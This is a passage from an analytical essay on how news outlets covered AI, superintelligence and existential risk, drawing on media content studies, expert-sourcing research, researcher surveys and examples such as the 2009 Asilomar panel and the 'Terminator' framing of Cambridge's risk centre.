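Expensive newspapers are also a poor guide to what most people read. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared AI coverage on 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*, in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the abstract says tenfold. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles collected came from before the release, and the five Indian sites had published very little before then. For Fox readers, AI would have become a regular subject very suddenly, while coverage in the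 *New York Times* had been growing for over a decade.

A column in The Irish Times from August 2025 gives a rough measure of how much AI coverage has grown. The columnist searched Factiva, a large global news database, for headlines that mentioned AI on the first Monday in August. There were nine in 2015, including two about the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei, 110 in 2020, 140 in 2022, 764 in 2024 and more than 2,100 in 2025. One day a year is a tiny sample, and a single big announcement could distort it, but a fifteenfold rise from 2022 to 2025 is too large to be explained by the choice of day.

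Raw totals also depend on how many articles a database holds. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, avoided this problem by calculating a share of everything *The Wall Street Journal* published. Shen searched 387,051 articles from 2016 to 2025 for those containing at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 words for risk or uncertainty. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, most steeply after 2022.

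An article could count toward the second figure, one in 13, without being about the dangers of AI. A story that mentions a chatbot in one paragraph and fear of a recession in another would qualify. Shen used a computer to sort the articles into 18 topics, then read 20 typical articles from each. In four of the topics, at most three of the 20 contained anything substantial about harm from AI.

### How much of it concerned loss of control

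In a content analysis by Chuan and colleagues, trained coders classified a sample of 399 articles by fixed rules. "Threat" was the main topic of 34 articles, or about one in twelve, compared with 143 for business and the economy. The coders also scored how specifically each article described a risk. Articles that raised job losses or privacy tended to go into detail, but those that raised a threat to human existence did so only vaguely, so much of this coverage would not count as serious treatment.

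Vicsek and colleagues coded 208 newspaper articles from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, all with AI as a central topic. Only a few mentioned a threat to human existence, and 9% mentioned unforeseen or runaway risks of any kind. More than half discussed AI's shortcomings. Nine in ten were mainly about the present, so the newspapers were mostly reporting what existing products could and couldn't do.

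The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent from these articles, which appeared seven to eight years after Bostrom's book. Writers who used the terms tended to criticise them as unrealistic or part of the hype. In one piece, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell urged scientists to build useful models instead of "claiming they're creating über-intelligence".

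That remark about three newspapers in a single year is the closest thing to a measurement of how often the news used the two terms. No published count of "AGI" or "superintelligence" in general news over time has been found for any period up to 2026. Anyone who starts one now will have to filter out a lot of unrelated material, because since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.

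The tone of coverage changed after ChatGPT's release, though researchers disagree about how. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of articles containing some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two annotators each read 400 sentences that used such language, half from before the release and half from after. The share in which AI itself was the source of danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Much of this was about fraud and exam cheating, but the share about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to nearly 30%. Vicsek and colleagues cite similar evidence from Roe and Perkins (2023), who studied 671 British headlines from January to May 2023.

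Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, reached a more positive conclusion. They used software to score the tone of 24,827 articles about language models from 2018 to 2023, and rated most of them neutral to positive, except those on regulation and security. Their choice of sources probably explains some of the difference. The collection includes 1,921 items from PR Newswire and 1,155 from Business Wire, which distribute companies' own announcements. *The Wall Street Journal*, the largest American national newspaper in the collection, contributed 607 articles.

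AI coverage varies even among the big newspapers. In the year that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 58% of the *Journal*'s AI articles focused mainly on benefits, compared with 29% of those in *The Washington Post*. A result that relies heavily on one newspaper therefore partly reflects that newspaper's outlook.

### Fifth of six

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the widest comparison of AI dangers in the news. It covers English-language articles published by national outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to summarise and classify every harm they reported. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy, 14.2% covered cognitive risks such as over-reliance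 on AI, and 8.3% covered unsafe content. Existential risks came fifth at 7.2%, ahead of only environmental risks at 1.9%.

The existential share was 7.2% overall, and somewhat higher in Europe and the Middle East (9.0%) and in right-leaning outlets (9.1%). These figures cover a period when hundreds of executives and academics signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, yet they do not suggest that the subject dominated the news.

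Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, but two limitations weaken this result. The researchers began with 12 categories and dropped half of them because GPT-4o classified those poorly, so existential risk's rank among all 12 is unknown. They could also retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mainly because of paywalls and dead links.

The choice of categories affects the count even more. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, classified articles from six countries using a list of risks compiled at MIT. The list has no separate heading for extinction, so the study put warnings that AI might annihilate humankind under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", together with complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails break easily. That category appeared in 20% of the American articles. Someone could quote the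 first study to show that the press neglects extinction and the second to suggest that it is part of a major theme, although the two samples overlap in period and method.

### A worked example: Nerlich's two totals

Nerlich's is the only count based on a direct search for the language of existential risk. Her search of the Nexis news database on June 8, 2023, found about 200 articles in British newspapers and more than 2,000 in all English-language news since 2005.

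The whole British press published two hundred articles in the 15.6 years since the first one, in October 2007, or about 13 a year. All the English-language outlets in the database together published two thousand over roughly 18.5 years, which is about 108 a year, or two a week.

These averages don't show when the articles appeared. Nerlich describes interest as climbing from around 2017 and exploding in 2023. If, for illustration, half of the British articles had appeared in 2023, the average would be between six and seven a year for the earlier years and about 19 a month for the first five months of 2023. The total of 200 is equally consistent with that history and a much steadier one.

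A rising number of articles doesn't prove rising interest in the risk, either. Excluding those about Ai Weiwei, the Factiva headlines went from seven in 2015 to 140 in 2022, a twentyfold increase. If a newspaper's AI coverage grew at the same rate, one article on existential risk in 2015 and 20 in 2022 would make up the same fraction of that coverage. The increase Nerlich describes began around the time that, according to Vicsek and colleagues, AI coverage of every kind started to grow, so it could be a side effect of that growth.

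The two sources do show that Nerlich's articles were a small share of AI coverage. If every day in 2022 had been like that Monday in August, Factiva would have held about 51,000 AI headlines for the year. Nerlich's average of 108 articles is 0.2% of that. Even if all 2,000 of her articles had come out in 2022, they would be only 4%.

The estimate is crude, because the databases cover different outlets and Mondays may be busier than weekends. But even if the 51,000 were cut in half, the share would be only 8%, and that is under a very generous assumption. Factiva's figure also leaves out articles that mention AI only in the text, and adding them would make the share smaller. The phrase "existential risk" was rare in AI news before mid-2023. Only yearly figures from a single database could show whether it was becoming more common before ChatGPT.

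### What the searches miss and what they wrongly include

It would be convenient to join these results into one line running from 1986 to 2025, but the searches are too different for that.

| Count | Where it looked | What it looked for | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | *The New York Times* | Paragraphs with "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" | 1986–2016 |
| Nerlich | Nexis, English-language news | "Existential risk" with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" | 2005 to June 2023 |
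| Chuan and colleagues | Five US newspapers, through LexisNexis and ProQuest | "Artificial intelligence" | 2009–2018 |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, through ProQuest | AI as a main subject | 2010–2024 |
| The Irish Times | Factiva, worldwide | AI in the headline | One August Monday a year, 2015–2025 |
| Shen | *The Wall Street Journal* | An AI term and a risk term in the same article | 2016–2025 |
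| Xian and colleagues | ProQuest, 703 outlets | Names of language models | 2018–2023 |
| Allaham and colleagues | National outlets in 27 countries, through the GDELT news database | 41 AI keywords | January 2022 to October 2024 |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites, through Google | "AI", "ChatGPT" or "machine learning" | May 2022 to May 2023 |

Searches for fixed words, like Nerlich's, miss synonyms and so make press coverage seem to start later than it did. Older stories are especially hard to find. Fast and Horvitz searched summaries of *New York Times* articles from 1956 to 1986 and found only 40 that referred to AI. The earliest was from 1977, so they missed the newspaper's 1958 stories about the Perceptron. Searching for "robot" would not have helped much, because in the 1950s the word usually referred to guided missiles.

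Passing mentions, by contrast, inflate the totals. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 530,445 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 that contained an AI-related term, including terms as loose as "big data" or "bot". To keep to the subject, it analyses only the text within two sentences of a search term. That text averaged 84 words per article, while the full articles averaged 789, so about nine-tenths of a typical article was about something else.

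Some search matches have nothing to do with AI. Xian and colleagues noticed that a search for Google's PaLM model also returned articles about palms, so they began requiring the company's name too. Shen accepted "AI" only in capitals, to exclude people with the surname Ai, and dropped "LLM" because it can mean a law degree as well as a large language model.

Duplicate articles are a bigger problem. Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved 15,539 articles, then removed 4,827 as complete or near-complete duplicates and another 4,525 because the article itself never mentioned AI. Just under two in five remained. Nerlich reports no such step, so her 2,000 may include many reprints. The *Irish Times* column about Factiva is a reprint from the *Financial Times*, and a database that holds both newspapers could count it twice.

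Whether a reprint should count depends on what is being measured. If a news agency's story on superintelligence runs in 50 newspapers, 50 sets of readers can learn about the idea, but only one reporter has looked into it. Reprints should therefore be included when measuring what the public could have read, but they are misleading as a measure of how much work journalists put in.

### Nobody has counted the specialists

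All these figures describe only news coverage. To measure a delay in sustained coverage, someone would also have to count the same words in the same way in specialist writing.

Two of the studies compared newspapers with social media. Fast and Horvitz used their labelled paragraphs to train a program to detect worry about losing control, then ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The trend was much like the one in *The New York Times*, which suggests that the newspaper was not far behind its online readers. Anthis and colleagues compared their newspaper articles with 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. But neither group of users consists of specialists in the subject, and both comparisons begin decades after Good's paper.

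Someone could make a better comparison by searching the archive of the Extropians' mailing list for "superintelligence" year by year, but the result might not mean much. People joined that list to discuss such things, so the term would probably be common from the first month, and the apparent delay would mostly reflect when the list began.

AI journals and conference papers would make a fairer comparison, because they, like newspapers, covered many other subjects. If discussion of human-level machines was also rare there until the 2010s, then newspapers lagged behind a few enthusiasts but not behind the field. Goertzel and Pennachin complained in 2007 that scientists paid little attention to such work, which suggests that a count would find it was rare.

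## Whom reporters asked, and what those experts said

Goertzel and Pennachin complained that scientists ignored human-level AI. This may explain the delay in news coverage, since reporters who relied on AI scientists for news about AI would rarely have heard the subject mentioned.

Imagine a newspaper reporter in 2005 who comes across Good's argument about machines that design better machines. She can't tell whether a program could really redesign itself, and her article is due that evening, so she phones two or three people with standing, such as a professor at a famous university, the president of a professional society or the head of a company laboratory. If they disagree, she has a story about a scientific dispute. If they all tell her that such machines are many decades away, she drops the idea, or writes it up as a curiosity and quotes a professor to reassure readers. Her article will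 reflect their views, which may not be typical of the field. The next reporter to take up the subject finds her article and phones the same people.

### Indexing, in politics and in science

The political scientist W. Lance Bennett described a similar habit in political journalism in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990). He hypothesised that leading news organisations "index" the range of views they publish to the range that politicians and officials express in mainstream debate. When politicians agree, critics outside government mostly drop out of the news, even if much of the public shares their doubts.

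Bennett tested the idea on four years of *New York Times* coverage of American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. He also describes telling Tom Brokaw, the anchor of NBC's evening news, that most American media had dropped El Salvador once Congress agreed on a policy there, although many of the country's problems remained. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

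According to Bennett, editors judge which views are legitimate by listening to prominent officials and groups with the power to affect the outcome, not to isolated dissenters. Outsiders occasionally get into the news, but usually through protests or lawbreaking, which put them in a bad light. Something milder happened to the Extropians when *The Observer* introduced them to its readers as a cult.

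Applying the hypothesis to science news means replacing officials with recognised scientists, which also changes the reason for trusting the sources. Journalists can defend their reliance on politicians by pointing out that voters chose them. Computer scientists' authority depends instead on knowing more than other people, and it extends only to questions they have studied. An expert on computer vision knows how well programs recognise faces, but may have thought no more than the reporter about what will happen in 2045.

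Most AI researchers had never published an opinion on superintelligence. Members of Congress debate in public and then vote, so a reporter can see how far they disagree, but she could learn the range of researchers' views only by asking many of them. In practice, she would hear from the researchers who liked talking to reporters.

The last difference is that Congress can fund a rebel army by agreeing to do so, but professors who agree that a machine is a century away may still be wrong.

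The revised hypothesis is that coverage of a scientific claim follows the views of recognised scientists who talk about it in public. Coverage should then increase when one of them publicly disagrees with the others. The bursts of 2000 and 2014 fit this fairly well, since Joy, Hawking and Russell repeated arguments that others had made years earlier. But Hawking was also one of the most famous people alive, and Musk got just as much attention without having done any AI research, so these episodes don't show whether scientific standing or fame drew the coverage.

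### The Asilomar panel

A better test came in 2009, because it involved respected AI researchers whom few newspaper readers had heard of. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society. He commissioned a study of the long-term effects of AI, including the possibility that machines would match or surpass human intelligence and people would lose control of them.

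AAAI's website lists the panel's 25 members. Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired it together, and the other members included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Oren Etzioni and Margaret Boden. The panel held its main meeting on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar on the California coast. Horvitz chose Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering.

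The panel's terms of reference cite Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity, and commit it to responding to concerns about loss of control. But Vinge was not a member, and neither were Kurzweil, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The field's leading scientists were to assess an outside idea without the people who had developed it. This is normal for a profession, but it made a sceptical answer more likely.

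In their interim report, the two chairs described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They also recorded support for more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems, and suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

John Markoff, who had covered Joy's essay nine years earlier, reported on the meeting in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, which ran on the front page of *The New York Times* on Sunday, July 26, 2009. He wrote that the researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet, though the headline alone suggested that the panel feared superintelligence. The researchers worried more about robots that could kill on their own, criminals using speech synthesis to impersonate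 people, software that mined personal information from phones, and the loss of jobs.

Markoff summarised Good's argument and gave Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil a sentence or two each, but he interviewed Horvitz, Mitchell and Paul Berg, the biologist who had organised the 1975 meeting. Horvitz compared the enthusiasm for superintelligent machines to belief in the Rapture. Mitchell had arrived thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions" and left wanting to speak out, chiefly about how much data companies and others were collecting on people's lives.

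This is an example of indexing. Markoff did nothing wrong, since he asked the most qualified people available and reported their conclusion accurately. The idea reached the front page because a scientific society had decided to discuss it. Horvitz said that AAAI had to make some kind of statement because of "the rising voice of the technorati". The bloggers and futurists therefore helped bring about the coverage indirectly, by worrying AI researchers, whom Markoff then interviewed.

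The panel was less united than its summary suggests. Five days after the story ran, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote on his blog that it "read a bit like a bad science fiction story" (Fortnow 2009, *The Singularity*), but he knew several members of the panel and had talked to one, David McAllester. McAllester wouldn't name a date for the singularity, but he told Fortnow that it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

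McAllester expected two milestones. The first was that people would converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second was that a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would then improve itself again. McAllester called this the "AI chain reaction", which is essentially Good's argument. Fortnow disagreed with all of it because he believed people think in ways computers never can.

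McAllester was one of 25 members, so "generally discounted" may well have been a fair summary. But he chaired the focus group on the pace of progress, concerns and control, the part of the study closest to Good's question. Readers of a front-page story that quoted him would have learned that the experts disagreed, and that one of the specialists assigned to the question thought it might be settled within their lifetimes. ChatGPT reached his first milestone thirteen years later, well within the couple of decades he had given it.

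In 2009, readers could find McAllester's view only on a blog about computational complexity. *New Scientist* also covered the study, two days after the *Times* story was first published, under a headline that was a question about the worst that could happen. Horvitz's page for AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the article under media coverage.

### Ten scholars and 70% of the mentions

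Several later studies have counted which experts reporters turn to. One found that ten scholars get about 70% of the attention. Ryazanov and colleagues repeat this finding slightly inaccurately, attributing that share to the ten most cited AI scholars. That would mean reporters were going to the leading researchers, but the original study found nearly the opposite.

Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, used Google Scholar to find people with an academic email address who listed AI, machine learning or a related subject as their field. They took the 150 most cited in the United States and 149 in Britain, then counted how often each name appeared alongside AI terms in 80 American and 34 British news outlets from 1980 to September 2019. The ten scholars with the most news mentions received 70.0% of all mentions in the American sample and 76.9%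 in the British one. The ten with the most academic citations received 3.6% and 7.5%.

Of the 299 scholars, 176 had no news mentions. Some of them were physicists or geneticists who use AI methods and had no reason to appear in stories about AI, so this figure slightly overstates the neglect. The 70% is also a share only of the mentions that went to people on the list. The list excluded anyone without an academic email address, including Musk, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, so the study can't show what share of all AI coverage went to those ten scholars.

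The best predictor of being in the news was a paid job at a company. Scholars with such jobs made up 16% of the combined sample but received 64.8% of the mentions. In Brennen and colleagues' statistical model, an industry job was associated with about 21 times as many mentions in the United States and 35 times as many in Britain, though they acknowledge that these estimates are uncertain. Without the model, the average number of mentions per scholar was still about 11 times as high for those with industry jobs in the United States and 8 times as high in Britain.

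It isn't clear that the company jobs caused the attention, because Google and its rivals were hiring prominent academics in those years and may have preferred those who were already well known. Brennen and colleagues also interviewed 17 British technology journalists, whose accounts suggest how the concentration builds up. One estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Another said that when reporters find somebody who speaks well, they "stick to them for maybe too long". A tabloid reporter admitted to reusing information from other people's articles, so someone quoted once could appear in several newspapers without being interviewed again.

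### What company sources talked about

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), covered everyone reporters used as a source, not only academics, in eight months of AI coverage by six British outlets. In a later review of the research, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reports that nearly 60% of the articles were tied to a company's product, initiative or announcement. He also reports that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

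A company launching a product usually offers reporters someone to talk to about it, which may help explain why newspaper articles on AI just before ChatGPT's release dealt mostly with the present. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were also more positive when only the people who made or sold an AI tool discussed it.

Yet relying on industry sources didn't necessarily keep superintelligence out of the news. DeepMind's founders had set out to build AGI, and Musk, a company executive, was warning about it loudly. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a Reuters Institute summary of the 2018 research, reports that 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. Some may have done so for other reasons, such as Tesla's self-driving cars. Even so, a British reader in 2018 was probably more likely to come across the argument that superintelligence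 is dangerous through Musk than through anyone who had worked on it.

The same three researchers later argued that British news had been describing something close to AGI without using the term. In *What to expect when you're expecting robots* (2022), they examined how reporters choose sources and draw comparisons, and concluded that these choices led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that together could solve nearly any problem. The article is a close reading of news texts and doesn't count them, so it can't show how common the pattern was. But their argument would explain why readers heard that AI would cure cancer, run power grids and deliver coffee, which suggests a very general ability, yet heard much less about what it would mean for a single machine to have that ability.

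Canada is a useful comparison because two founders of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, worked there. Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues used software to identify the people and topics in 7,244 articles on AI from five Canadian publications between 2012 and 2021, and interviewed 14 journalists, for *Training the News* (2022). They found that computer scientists were the main experts in this coverage, and that nearly 45% of the French-language articles ran in the business pages. One journalist asked them who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it".

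Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, report that Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times, in 344 of the articles they studied. Hawking was the most-mentioned critic of AI, with 71 mentions. No researcher who studied AI critically, whether in the social sciences or another field, had more than 40.

The three researchers rightly present this as neglect of AI's critics, but by critics they mostly mean people who write about racism, surveillance and the power of technology companies. The researchers object to warnings about the distant future because such warnings overshadow those problems. Hawking's best-known complaint about AI was that it might end the human race. If reporters mentioned him for that reason, Canadian newspapers were giving the superintelligence argument more space than any social scientist's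 criticism, though they were presenting it through a physicist. By relying on a small group of regular experts, reporters were leaving out more than one kind of outsider.

News coverage that depends on a few experts can also change quickly if those experts change their minds. Bengio and Hinton, whom reporters already used as sources, both began warning publicly about advanced AI in 2023. The Logic, a Canadian news site, has since quoted a critic who blames the two for a "negative narrative" that puts Canadians off using AI.

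Nobody has shown whom reporters consulted in the 1980s and 1990s, when the gap between news coverage and specialist discussion was widest. The British study covers part of one later year, the Canadian one begins in 2012, and the 1980–2019 figures are not broken down by decade. A research team in the Netherlands is working on a longer history. The summary of *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026) mentions a shift in the types of expert that five newspapers used, but does not yet give numbers.

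### What researchers thought when somebody asked them

The experts reporters heard from do not seem to have been unusual. In 2009, "generally discounted" was probably a fair description of the field as well as of the Asilomar panel. The closest thing to a survey of the field from that period is a poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose more than fifty years and another 50 chose never. The poll is only a rough guide because anyone in the room could vote, including students, but its results agree with what the panel told Markoff three years later and with the 1972 survey of computer scientists.

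In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of researchers for the year by which human-level machine intelligence would be as likely as not to exist. One group was the hundred most cited AI authors. Only 29 of them replied, and their median answer was 2050. Bostrom had an obvious interest in the result.

In a larger survey in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The 352 who responded, about a fifth of those contacted, collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

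The answers depended heavily on the wording. The same survey's forecast for when machines would be able to do every task was 45 years, but its forecast for every human job was about 122 years. Because the two questions mean nearly the same thing, many respondents can't have had a settled view. A reporter who phoned one of them would have got an honest guess, which readers would have taken for expert knowledge.

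Oren Etzioni, who had been on the 2009 panel, thought that Bostrom was giving the public a false impression and ran his own poll in 2016. He asked AAAI's fellows, an honorary group of senior researchers, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen. Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

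Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question he asked the fellows about timing. They were right, because someone can expect superintelligence in forty years and be very worried about it, as people worry about the climate of 2060. The poll also suggests that three-quarters of these senior researchers expected superintelligence eventually, which would have surprised most newspaper readers in 2016.

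Reporters seem to have reflected the field's opinion about timing quite well, at least until the early 2010s. They did much worse at showing how widely opinions varied, or that many ordinary researchers, if asked directly, saw some chance of disaster. Those researchers were busy with other work, not hiding their concern, and people don't usually contact a newspaper about a 5% chance of disaster around the middle of the century.

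### Specialists who were hard to quote

Many of the specialist commentators were poorly placed to fill that gap themselves. Some had excellent credentials. Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, Vinge taught at San Diego State University, and Bostrom was at Oxford. But the people who worked full-time on the danger were mostly at the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky, the best known of them, had never attended high school or university. If an editor asked why the newspaper should believe him, the reporter would have had to explain his arguments at length, which wasn't necessary when quoting a professor.

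The arguments were also hard to quote. Yudkowsky's main work runs to hundreds of thousands of words, and later posts on LessWrong rely on earlier ones. Writers there used terms such as "Friendly AI", which meant a machine whose goals are safe for humanity, but a newcomer could easily think it meant a polite machine. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, even a stupid one. The idea is simple, and the paperclip story explains it well, but the story also sounds like a joke.

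Reporters who sought these people out found some of them reluctant to talk. The British journalist Tom Chivers reviewed *Superintelligence* for *The Telegraph* in 2014 and then wrote *The AI Does Not Hate You*, a sympathetic book about the community around LessWrong, whose members call themselves rationalists. Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, the author of the popular blog Slate Star Codex, were still wary of him. Rationalists enjoy discussing unpopular ideas in public, so they have good reason to fear a reporter looking for one embarrassing sentence.

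Scott Alexander's dispute with *The New York Times* became the best-known case. Alexander, who worked as a psychiatrist, blogged under his first and middle names. In June 2020 he deleted his blog except for one post explaining why. Cade Metz, a *Times* technology reporter, was writing about the blog and had told him that the article would be mostly positive and would mention how early the blog's readers had taken the coronavirus seriously. But Metz had also discovered his surname and said that the newspaper's policy was to print it. Alexander objected that his patients would find the blog and that he had already received death threats.

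Thousands of people signed a petition asking the *Times* to leave out Alexander's full name. Many of his readers concluded that the newspaper wanted to harm him, and some urged others not to cooperate with Metz. Reporters also had a case for printing the name, because Alexander was an influential writer, his name was not hard to find, and newspapers normally identify the people they write about. In January 2021 he ended that part of the dispute by publishing the name himself on a new blog.

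Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared in February 2021 and treated the blog as a way to understand the people who run technology companies. It gave a lot of space to the blog's discussions of race, sex and free speech. It mentioned the rationalists' fear of AI and their links to people who built it, but didn't examine whether the fear was justified. Alexander complained that Metz had made him seem to share the political scientist Charles Murray's views on race by citing a post in which he agreed with Murray about something else.

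The dispute came too late to cause much of the delay, and the article was about a blog that covered many subjects besides AI. But it made an already wary group more cautious at a time when very few reporters covered AI regularly. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 3,098 articles on AI from four British and American outlets over eleven years. Metz alone had written more than 200 of them, or about one in fifteen.

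## Science fiction, religion and failed forecasts as reasons for dismissal

Reporters dismiss most strange claims without calling an expert. Newspapers regularly hear from people who say they have refuted Einstein or built a perpetual-motion machine, and editors can't investigate them all, so they judge a claim by how it sounds and who is making it. Claims about superintelligence were easy to dismiss on those grounds because they sounded like the plot of a film, many of the people who believed them sounded religious, and AI researchers had been predicting thinking machines since the 1950s.

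Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who studied existential risk, argued in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* that people dismiss a message as silly if it offends common sense, would make no practical difference, comes from people of low status, or is politically unacceptable. Only the first reason has much to do with whether the message is true. People also judge things silly by association, much as disgust spreads by contact, so a serious paper about machine goals seems silly if it reminds them of a silly film.

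Sandberg accepted that people need some filter like this. He thought even a little research into the risk of summoning demons would probably be a waste. But he complained that many people would put machine intelligence in the same category without finding out that experts disagreed about it.

### Inside and outside respectable debate

Newsrooms have their own version of this filter. The media scholar Daniel Hallin described it in a 1986 book about coverage of the Vietnam War, and the press critic Jay Rosen explains it in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009). Hallin's diagram looks like a doughnut. The hole contains views that journalists think everyone shares, so they see no need to look for an opposing side. The ring contains disputes they consider legitimate, which they try to report neutrally. Views outside the doughnut are those that journalists and mainstream politicians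 reject as "unworthy of being heard", and journalists either leave them out of the news or present them as radical or impossible.

The press has shifted several times between treating superintelligence as a subject of legitimate debate and dismissing or ignoring it. Burck treated it as legitimate in 1964, when he reported it in *Fortune* as a dispute among scientists. It had largely dropped out of the news a few years after the 1970 *Life* article, and in 1995 *The Observer* introduced people with related ideas as a cult. Bill Joy made it a subject of serious debate again for about a month in 2000. From 2014, with Hawking and Russell issuing warnings, the press usually treated it as legitimate.

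The subject's place in news coverage was still not secure in 2023. Price (2023) pointed out in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the White House and Downing Street were discussing the question by then. Yet that summer *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, and *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

Rosen adds that such moves usually happen without an announcement, and that a presidential candidate can make an issue legitimate just by talking about it. The history of superintelligence fits this quite well, since Joy and Hawking changed the subject's standing without adding much to the argument. But Hallin was writing about politics, where the number of people who hold a view is a good reason to report it, while the number who believe in an intelligence explosion has no bearing on whether one can happen.

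### Terminator studies

The clearest example of AI's association with film is the November 2012 announcement of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The university's notice, on the centre's website, described a proposed centre for "extinction-level" risks from biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence". AI came last, and the writer evidently expected its inclusion to surprise people.

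Reporters put science fiction first. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* ran under a picture of the robot from *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer system called Skynet turns on humanity. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) included the phrase "believe it or not". Fox News' *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*, credited to the British tabloid *The Sun* and illustrated with two film stills, called the subject "Terminator studies".

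The stories were better than their headlines suggested. Fox quoted Huw Price's worry about handing control of the planet to intelligences that are "simply indifferent to us", and the BBC quoted him on machines that "are not malicious". This is the central point of Bostrom's argument, and *The Sun* had presented it to tabloid readers. But the picture above it was a reference to Skynet, which hates people and fights them, so a reader who remembered only the picture would have come away with the idea Price was trying to correct.

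Film also makes the danger look survivable. *Not Built to Think About AI*, a 2011 web essay from Facing the Intelligence Explosion, points out that a story needs a fight either side could win, and that nobody would enjoy one in which humans suddenly lose. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and every example of machine takeover was fictional.

Sandberg thought the problem reinforced itself. In his account, editors want a contrast, such as killer robots being studied at a university as old as Cambridge. They illustrate the story with a familiar image, other outlets copy it, and the next journalist forms an impression of the subject from that coverage. Scientists made the connection to science fiction too. Bishop's *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* describes a 1997 book by Kevin Warwick, a professor at the University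 of Reading, who thought some robots already had the brain power of an insect. Warwick predicted that robots would soon match cats and then people, after which a "Terminator" machine could quickly become real. Hawking and his co-authors also opened their 2014 article in *The Independent* with a Hollywood film.

The jokes did not keep the centre out of the news. A LessWrong thread, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge*, noted that Google News listed 119 sources for the story. Many were probably copies, but the number is still large compared with the roughly 200 British articles on AI and existential risk that Nerlich later found across almost sixteen years. The technology tabloid *The Register* told readers in a headline that they were more likely to die from robots than cancer. Two months later, Price (2013) opened *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for *The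 New York Times*, with a similar remark that Jaan Tallinn had made in a taxi, and used it to explain how a philosopher came to take the subject seriously.

### Horgan against Kurzweil

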